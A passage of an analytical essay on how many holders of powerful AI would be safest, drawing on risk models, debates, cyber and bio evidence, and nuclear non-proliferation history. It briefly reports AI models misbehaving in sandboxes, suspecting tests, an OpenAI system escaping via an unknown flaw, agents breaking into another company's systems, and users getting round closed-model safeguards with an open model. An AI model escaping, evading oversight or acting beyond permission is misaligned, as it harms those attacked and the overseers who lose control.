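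Those institutions can fail. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, counted 59 episodes of substantial democratic decline since 1993, 36 of which ended in democratic breakdown. They found that most democracies since 1900 avoided such a decline, but only about one in five of those that began to decline escaped breakdown. Democracies did better where courts could strongly constrain the executive.

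Countries often recover from growing autocracy, though. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025), in *When autocratization is reversed*, found that 52% of episodes since 1900 were later reversed, as were 73% of those in the last 30 years. The two sets of results are compatible, because a country can lose its democracy and then regain it.

These figures support preferring a democracy with strong courts to an autocracy as the holder of powerful AI, but they don't support trusting that democracy without further checks. Recovery takes time, and it may depend on strikers, soldiers and officials whom AI has replaced by then. The record mostly covers how governments treat their own citizens, so it is much weaker evidence of how a democracy would use overwhelming power against foreigners.

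### Which differences would last

The measured differences between developers are largest for misuse. In the American tests, DeepSeek's model complied with malicious requests about 12 times as often as rival models did. A careful developer's advantage can last only while it keeps its weights secure and nobody else releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Stronger models would make misuse more dangerous.

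For loss of control, present evidence suggests that holders can do a great deal, since precautions almost eliminated serious misbehaviour by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests. Whether that would continue depends on how well precautions work against stronger systems, as some invented figures show:

| | Risk with no precautions | Risk with a careful holder | Risk with a careless holder |
|---|---|---|---|
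| Present system | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Stronger system, same precautions still work | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Stronger system that evades most precautions | 40% | 36% | 38% |

In the first two rows, the careful holder's precautions prevent 90% of disasters and the careless holder's prevent 50%. The gap between their risks of disaster grows from 0.8 to 16 percentage points as the system becomes more dangerous. In the last row, the same precautions prevent only 10% and 5%, and the gap shrinks to two points. The choice of holder could therefore matter more as systems become more dangerous, but very little once precautions prevent few disasters.

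People who favour careful developers expect something like the second row, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the third. Sandbox misbehaviour has fallen, which is some evidence for the second row. There are also reasons to worry about the third: monitoring has weakened, models often suspect they are being tested, and the OpenAI escape used an unknown flaw. None of this evidence comes from a system much more capable than the people overseeing it.

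Differences in how holders would use their power may be the most durable, because they come from laws and institutions as well as engineering. Strong courts and free elections would still matter if a powerful system did exactly what its holder wanted, unless the holder could use the system to ignore them.

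## How risk changes with the number of holders

Each new holder adds another chance of catastrophe but makes it harder for any one of them to dominate everyone else. A simple model with invented numbers shows how many holders would be safest.

### Adding up the dangers

Suppose each holder independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse, an accident or loss of control. The probability that all *n* holders avoid catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, that probability is 0.5% with one holder, 4.9% with 10, 39.4% with 100 and 99.3% with 1,000.

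Now suppose a sole holder has a probability *s* of permanently dominating everyone else, and *n* holders cut this to *s*/*n* because they can resist one another. If *s* is 20%, the danger of domination is 20% with one holder, 10% with two and 2% with ten. Adding the two dangers gives these totals:

| Number of holders | *p* = 0.001% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.5% | 30.0% |
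| 2 | 10.0% | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 39.6% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 99.4% | over 99% |

As long as the risk of catastrophe is small, each extra holder raises it by about *p* and reduces the risk of domination by about *s*/*n*². The total risk is lowest when these two changes are equal in size, at *n* = √(*s*/*p*). If *p* is 0.5%, *n* is √40, or about six holders.

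Even with six holders, the total risk is 6.3%, which is over the 5% limit used in the earlier examples. No other number of holders brings it within the limit, although each holder has only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. So the generalising step can succeed even if no holder is especially dangerous. If that chance, *p*, were 0.3%, eight holders would bring the total to 4.9%.

With *p* at 0.001%, total risk is lowest at about 141 holders, where it falls below 0.3%. This doesn't justify giving the system to everybody, because with 100,000 holders, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe would be 63%.

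When *p* is 10%, the total risk is roughly 30% or more for any number of holders above zero. If nobody has the system, neither danger arises, but the model leaves out the benefits of AI and the dangers of enforcing a ban.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats *p* as a one-off chance. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula with an annual probability, so the risk builds up over time. If each of six holders has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% in about 23 years. If the danger of domination arises only once, two holders carry less total risk than six over a decade, though the total is still 19.5%. More holders can therefore be acceptable in a temporary arrangement than in a permanent one.

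The model also assumes that one holder's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But if all developers used the same training method, a fatal flaw in it would make them all fail together. If the chance of such a flaw were 0.5%, the risk of catastrophe from it would be 0.5% whether there were one holder or a hundred. If half of each holder's risk were shared in this way, the best number of holders would rise from six to nine, and the total risk would fall to 4.7%, which is within the limit.

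But shared weaknesses make holders worse at catching each other's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

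There is better evidence from programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Six developers may therefore provide fewer than six independent checks.

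Holders can also make each other more dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model several teams that each choose how much safety to give up to finish first. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the present model, suppose each rival adds 0.1 percentage points to every holder's *p*. Six holders would then each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The best number of holders would fall to four, with a total risk of 8.2%.

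Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. That would count against Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish what their best internal systems can do. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that this knowledge can either raise or lower the risk. Teams may cut corners on safety if they discover they are close, but they compete less if they discover they are far apart.

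Having more developers also makes it harder to stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that if more people can do frontier AI work, more of them have to agree to any pause.

Another assumption is that all holders are equally dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each project had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 30%, but it makes little sense to assign the same risk to a small research group and a leading company.

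Who the extra holders are can matter much more than how many there are. If five careful holders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk, including the danger of domination, is 4.5%. Adding a sixth holder with a 10% chance raises the total to 13.8%, even though the danger of domination falls. Sotos describes the extreme case, in which one holder obtains the technology in order to end civilisation. If that holder is certain to succeed, the others' caution makes no difference.

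Holders may also differ in power. Competition regulators often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results. For *n* equal firms the sum is 1/*n*, so the model's *s*/*n* is *s* times this sum. Suppose one AI developer has 75% of the computing power and five others have 5% each. The squares add up to 0.575, so the danger of domination would be 11.5%, compared with 3.3% for six equal developers. By this measure, power would be more concentrated than if two developers had equal shares.

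The form *s*/*n* is itself a guess. If six companies all obeyed the same government, that government would still have a 20% chance of dominating everyone, and the extra companies would only add to the risk of accidents. If two rivals could reliably stop each other from taking over, adding the second holder would eliminate the risk of domination, and the total risk would be about 1%. The dispute about merging the Western AI projects is partly about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

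### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every holder cared only about the common good, *p* might not be close to zero. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the action is taken, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

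Imagine five laboratories that each have a similar model and must decide whether to publish its weights. Publishing would actually do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question honestly, makes its own errors, and has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. (This is roughly the chance in one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, where the true value of acting is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.) The chance that the weights come out depends on who can decide:

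- If one laboratory decides for all five, it is 16%.
- If the five vote and respect the majority, it is 3%.
- If any laboratory can publish alone, it is 58%.

The same five laboratories, with the same judgement, are about 18 times as likely to make the mistake when each can act alone as when they vote. If one laboratory publishes the weights, they are public even if the other four rightly decided against it. Rabbits were introduced to Australia in a similar way. Many people could have released them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 thinking a few would do little harm.

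Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a law or a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

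When everyone has a veto, the curse works in reverse, and a single mistaken holder can block a good decision. If publishing the weights would do good, and each of the five laboratories has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it. The international AI project that Forethought describes would have this problem, because each founding government could switch off the data centres. A mistaken shutdown may be acceptable for a dangerous system, since the members can switch it on again, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

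One objection is that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember the times defiance succeeded better than the times it failed. They also suggest letting outsiders vote, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally.

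The objection is a good reason to protect employees who expose wrongdoing at an AI company, but not to let any one developer publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because millions of people who had no say in the decision might die.

### Offence and defence

Extra holders are much less dangerous, and may even make everyone safer, if defenders can stop most attacks. But a few malicious holders are enough to cause serious harm if one attack can succeed before anyone responds.

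The effect of extra holders also depends on who would have had the technology anyway. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In his illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to get a substitute, for example by theft, while ordinary defenders take about 1.4 years. After one year of restriction, the chance of having a substitute is 61% for an attacker and 50% for a defender. Publishing the model at the start would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

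An amateur with no other source would gain the full 100 points. Publication might therefore help a hospital defend itself against government hackers but be disastrous in a field where amateurs can do grave harm. Commey does not conclude that either policy is always better. He also considers giving defenders access before public release, which gives them a real head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute.

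#### Software

Project Glasswing was an experiment of roughly this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

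Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. They exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The firms disclosed far more flaws after the launch, so the share exploited fell, but the number did not clearly fall. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate change in either direction.

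Firms without the model may also have gained a little. Outside researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, found fewer flaws in the code of the firms with access and reported more in other firms' code.

Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so Mosk's results are evidence that giving a few defenders a strong model can help them. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone has one, which may be soon. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about eight months on security tests. By October 2026, an open model was finding real flaws, and about 95% of its reports were correct.

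Lbath and colleagues also examined public records from the past decade. Disclosures in 2026 were 2.3 times the 2025 level, and a growing share were serious. Neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to repair had noticeably changed. In one large set of disclosures, the median repair time had been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Companies can then take more than six months to install a fix on 90% of their machines.

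Together these delays total nine or ten months, longer than the eight-month gap. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of software, but it suggests that finding flaws first is not enough if owners are slow to fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling a company's network. In the model, a surge of discovered flaws overwhelms the people who fix them.

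Attacking and defending AI agents are fairly evenly matched in direct contests. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment with 23 contests in which defenders fixed 54.3% of the flaws and attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. When the researchers required defenders to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. In real attacks, defenders often need to prevent every intrusion.

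So far, evidence from software does not support the fear that every new holder gives attackers a lasting advantage. But there is still little evidence, because open models have only recently become good enough to test this fear.

#### Biology

Attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology, as Amodei suspects, because a pathogen can spread while defenders test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

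Nielsen calls a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity a "recipe for ruin". Nobody yet knows of one, but scientists in the 2000s accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse vaccinated against mousepox.

There are also people who would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, partly because it lacked skill in using its weapons, but AI might make up for that.

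Nielsen accepts that measures such as screening DNA orders will probably work in the short term, since dealing with problems as they arise has usually been enough. But he worries that superintelligence will produce dangers faster than institutions can respond.

Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a rough guide to how many could use such a technique to end civilisation if one made that possible. If all of them could, each would need to have less than about a one in 26 million chance of triggering a disaster each year for civilisation to have an even chance of surviving a century. Many of them probably could not make such a weapon, and good defences would reduce the number who could. But AI might give the same ability to millions of people with no training.

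Open models were already close to closed ones on some relevant tests in 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, before release and found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Answering such questions is much easier than making a pathogen, so the result does not show that the release was dangerous. It does suggest that keeping the best model closed did little to delay others' access to similar capabilities.

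*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of a model with expert skill in virology. Commey's reasoning supports this, since amateurs would gain the most from publication and one success could be enough. A model that finds software flaws might therefore be safer with thousands of holders, while the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might be too dangerous for more than a few people to hold, or for anyone. If one model can do both, the biological danger should determine who may have the weights.

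### One controller or many

In 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated whether it would be worse for one or a few people to control a superintelligence that obeyed orders, or for many people to have their own powerful AI. They exchanged drafts and revised their statements for about ten rounds before publishing, but still disagreed.

Herd thinks one controller would probably be the lesser evil. He argues that past rulers did terrible things largely because they competed for wealth or feared losing power, and that many of the worst famines came from ignorance and bad management. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, honest advice whenever he wanted it, and so much wealth that generosity would cost him almost nothing. Herd believes most people wish others more good than harm, so such a ruler would probably become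 kinder over time. He still puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%.

Herd is more afraid of many people having AI that can invent weapons and build stronger AI. He argues that defenders would have to win in every field, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while whoever attacked first might win everything. Preventing such attacks might require constant surveillance of everyone, which would concentrate power anyway. More holders would also mean more chances for somebody to build an AI that escapes control. Herd says he would be undecided without that last danger.

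According to cousin_it, how a ruler treats his subjects depends mainly on how much more power he has than they do. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly. Herd could reply that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without forced labour. But cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and that did not protect them. A ruler who needed nothing from his subjects might impose his religion on them, replace them with creatures he liked better, or choose an AI that flattered him.

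On wide access, cousin_it argues that defences improve along with weapons. Somebody else's AI could design a cure for a homemade virus, and the police could shoot down a homemade drone. Small holders could resist the powerful a little but not threaten the world.

Herd's case for the kindly ruler seems too optimistic. In experiments by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, leaders with more power took more for themselves, even though their followers posed no threat. Herd could reply that generosity cost those leaders real money. But nobody has observed a person with completely secure power, and giving someone such power would be very hard to reverse if Herd turned out to be wrong. On the other side, cousin_it's claim that defences will keep up is plausible for software but much less convincing for engineered viruses.

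The model helps show where Herd and cousin_it disagree. If *s* and *p* are both 10%, one holder is best, with a total risk of 20%, compared with 24% for two. If *s* is 90% and *p* is 0.1%, the best number is 30, with a total risk of about 6%. Neither writer gave these figures, but the first pair is closer to Herd's view and the second to cousin_it's.

The earlier answer of about six holders would not reassure Herd or cousin_it. Herd expects several rivals with superintelligence to be more dangerous than one holder, because competition would bring back the fears that made past rulers cruel. cousin_it thinks rulers who helped ordinary people would be at a disadvantage, so the rulers who cared least about them would win. In the model, *s*/*n* measures the danger that one holder will dominate all the others, but six rulers could prevent that and still mistreat everybody else.

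Herd and cousin_it also disagree less than it seems. Herd thinks wide access to current open models, and perhaps the next generation, may well make the world safer, and he wants restrictions only when AI could threaten humanity's survival. He came to see their points as compatible, since cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge and he was warning against giving everyone AI that could take over the world. Both think either outcome would be bad. They would prefer that nobody build AI that powerful, or that developers build one that acts on good values instead of obeying its owner.

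## What nuclear non-proliferation shows

Governments have already tried to limit how many countries have one very dangerous technology, nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. In 2026 nine countries have them. People on different sides of the AI debate draw on this history. Ryan cites the nuclear treaties as proof that rivals can share institutions, and Ben Thompson compares Anthropic to a private nuclear power. Non-proliferation is also the clearest case of states agreeing that a weapon is too dangerous for most of them while a few keep it.

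### The attempt at common control

The first American proposal would eventually have applied the same rule to everyone. In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a group of officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. They doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel may also be able to make bomb material, and inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. If only the authority could legally run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove that a country was cheating.

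Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for cheating that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban and destroy all bombs first and set up controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Both sides had good reason to fear going first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to outsiders and given up its bomb project while the United States still had an arsenal. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security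 Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Stalin might have rejected any plan that let inspectors into his country, so the failure doesn't prove that common control is impossible. But any plan to share control of AI will face the same problem of who gives up what first. Forethought's proposed international project, for example, would let China join after the United States and its allies had founded it. That would put China in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946.

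### The bargain of 1968

By the end of 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, limits nuclear-weapon status to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It therefore recognises only these five, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting material to make them.

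The treaty's non-nuclear members get two promises in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help them develop it commit to doing so. Under Article VI, every member undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, regardless of how careful or peaceful the country is. China therefore qualified in 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, while Sweden and Switzerland did not. Supporters of the treaty never had to argue that the five nuclear-weapon states could be trusted with these weapons, only that it would be worse if more countries had them.

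India refused to sign the treaty, which would have let China keep its bombs while forbidding India to build its own. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first test. It also objected that the five nuclear powers had promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, attacked the arrangement in his essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

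India was largely right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has disarmed. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must both hold disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

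An unfair treaty can still be worth joining. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do too, and inspections give it reason to believe they have. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, began the campaign for a non-proliferation treaty at the UN in 1958. Argentina and Brazil, which had both been developing the means to make bomb material, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and both later joined the treaty. They benefited even though the treaty let five countries keep their weapons. The political scientist Joseph Nye defended this inequality in 1985 by arguing that the likely alternative was a more dangerous world with more nuclear states, not an equal world with none.

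This defence doesn't work as well for a country whose main enemy is one of the five. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. (Ukraine never had the codes to launch the missiles, so it is hard to know whether keeping them would have helped.)

The treaty is also not the only reason that just nine states have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Of the four nuclear states that the treaty doesn't recognise as such, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

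### Whether more nuclear states mean more danger

Kenneth Waltz, an American scholar of international relations, thought fear of proliferation was exaggerated. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that countries start wars when they expect to win without losing too much. Nuclear weapons make that very hard to expect, since even a small chance of losing a few cities outweighs almost anything a war could gain. A new nuclear state therefore needs only a small arsenal, as long as it can survive an attack. Waltz thought that even rulers who seem reckless would be careful, because they want to stay alive and in power. He favoured a slow spread, which would give countries time to adjust.

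Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that nuclear weapons are looked after by armed forces rather than by perfectly rational states. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, and complicated organisations have accidents and hide them. Sagan's 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, describes alarming examples from the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear state would. In October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Somebody had loaded a training tape that simulated an attack, and a satellite had come over the horizon at the same time.

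The historical record doesn't settle the argument. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, they fought for over two months in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Sagan could point out that nuclear weapons didn't prevent the war, and Waltz that it stayed small. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even if the risk had been 1% every year, there would have been about a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 81 years (0.99^81). The same risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not over a century.

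Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI because it requires a weapon that does nothing until its holder gives an order, a victim that can identify the attacker and retaliate, and an attacker with a lot to lose. An AI system that escapes its holder's control can act without an order. A terrorist who uses a model to make a virus may be hard to identify or retaliate against, and may have little to lose. The argument is more relevant to a few governments that keep their AI under control and can't use it to destroy each other's ability to retaliate.

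Sagan's argument applies to AI much better, because it concerns organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all let agents reach real targets during security exercises. People in New Jersey had mistaken a simulation for a real attack, whereas Mythos 5 tended to find bad reasons to think its real targets were simulated.

### Deterrence above, denial below

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known attempt to adapt nuclear policy to AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose one rule for rival great powers and another for what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorists and "small pariah states".

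Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power can be allowed to seek dominance through superintelligence. Like Aguirre, they think such a project would threaten everybody if it escaped control and the builder's rivals if it did not. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets too close, and they think the fear of sabotage should stop states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. A state could put a data centre deep underground to protect it from missiles, but it would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and insiders could still get at it.

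They want states to keep this vulnerability on purpose. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear exchange unharmed, and the three authors suggest a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections of the other's data centres. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time.

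Rogue actors are harder to deter, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would deny them access to advanced chips and dangerous models. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and tracking every chip. Chips could check their own location and stop working if someone smuggled them abroad or if they didn't receive regular permission to run. Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models and screen their customers.

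The generalising step therefore succeeds among the great powers, because a bid for dominance threatens the others whoever makes it. Beyond the great powers, the argument depends on who holds the AI. It allows the United States and China to have powerful AI, provided they don't bid for dominance, but doesn't allow a terrorist group or pariah state to have it. Most countries are neither great powers nor pariahs, and they could buy chips under licence. The few governments that controlled the supply of chips would probably decide which others were responsible enough. India's complaint would apply to that decision too, and the inequality would be harder to justify because most of the excluded countries would never have had a vote on it.

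The two rules can also conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep weights from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's work. It rates the risk of war under such a regime as high. Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to consider attacking a project that is close to success, but they treat this as a reason racing is dangerous, not a source of stability.

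Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger than MAIM. A state that retaliates after a nuclear explosion knows that somebody has attacked it. A state that wants to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence has to decide, before any harm has occurred, whether a data centre is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. It may lose everything if it waits too long, or start a war by attacking an ordinary commercial service if it acts too early.

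The history of nuclear weapons also gives little support to the claim that states will resort to sabotage by default. As Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. All five recognised nuclear states got the bomb without a rival destroying their projects. Perhaps superintelligence would frighten governments more than the bomb did, but this record is a bad sign for MAIM if it depends on their willingness to attack another great power.

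### Uranium and chips

Nuclear inspectors mostly keep track of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and checks whether that much could have gone missing. The system is imperfect. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

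Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. But a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests letting an AI system examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the site is making a dangerous new model, so that human inspectors don't learn any secrets. The paper calls this idea speculative, and each government would have to trust the AI that inspects its sites.

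For now, chips may be easier to restrict at the source than uranium, because many countries can mine uranium and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Stolen model weights can also be copied endlessly, unlike stolen plutonium. Restrictions also encourage the excluded country to build its own supply. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the second-tier American chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

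Article IV was a workable promise partly because power stations and bombs need different material. Most reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. The separation is far from perfect, because the same centrifuges can make both. Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites in Iran over this problem in June 2025. Peaceful and dangerous uses are much harder to separate in AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports what Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about a break-in to his company's systems by OpenAI's agents. His staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

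The closest AI equivalent to Article IV would be guaranteed access to a service, which could be a fair deal if the supplier had no power to cut off access during a dispute.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that nuclear weapons don't have aims of their own, so a nuclear state can have an accident, but its bombs won't try to escape. Physicists feared only once that a bomb would be a disaster for everyone, no matter who set it off. Before the first test, they worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can do a comparable calculation of the risk from superintelligence.

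If no holder could control superintelligence, a treaty that let existing holders keep it would protect nobody. The better precedents would then be the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and 1993 and ban those weapons for every member. They show that governments can accept that some weapons are too dangerous for anyone, including themselves. Agreement was probably easier because generals thought these weapons less useful than nuclear ones. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors. Governments would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban on superintelligence, unless they believed they would lose control of it themselves.

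### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders had already agreed on one narrow point about AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House put this in a written statement, and China's official summary echoed it.

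Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. They resumed in September 2026, just before Xi visited Washington, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. But in public that week, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

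Even so, the summit produced two written commitments, to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in or by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both governments, except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the agreement doesn't single out systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

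Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. A rule limited to major operations would still allow a drone to choose and kill an individual target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

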